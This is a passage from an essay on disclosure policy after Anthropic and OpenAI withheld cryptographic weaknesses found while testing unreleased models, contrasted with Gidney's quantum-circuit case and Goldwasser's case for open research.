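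The secret also lasted only about two months. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that a French researcher matched the circuits by reading the team's earlier papers. Gidney now concludes that "we should just publish openly", because he thinks announcing a secret result attracts people to the problem, assures them that a solution exists, and shows criminals whom to threaten.

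Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) kept much more secret in their joint statement of December 5. Each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or even the exact dates of discovery.

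Outsiders have no proof to check this time and must rely on the word of the two companies and the government. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets. Such disruption is a drawback of releasing a warning without enough detail for independent experts to judge how serious it is.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but wants it distinguished from slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that decades of open study made cryptography strong, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument does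 not depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their own defence, so the two sides agree that research should continue. They differ more in emphasis, since Goldwasser stresses independent review and the companies have so far shown their findings to few people.

A few days earlier, on November 30, Anthropic had published other results about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Goldwasser explains that the attack would need astronomically large quantum computers to threaten systems in use today. Publishing these results openly was an easy choice, because cryptographers could study them long before anyone could exploit them.

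The withheld weaknesses are a harder case. Gidney's experience suggests that other people may soon find them, especially now that they know there is something to find. But even a short delay is useful if organisations spend it replacing the vulnerable cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish doing so in their own systems in the first half of 2027. In the meantime, the two companies could let a few independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and say publicly whether the warning is justified. They have not set a date or condition for publishing the methods, and the end of their migration would be a natural time to reconsider.
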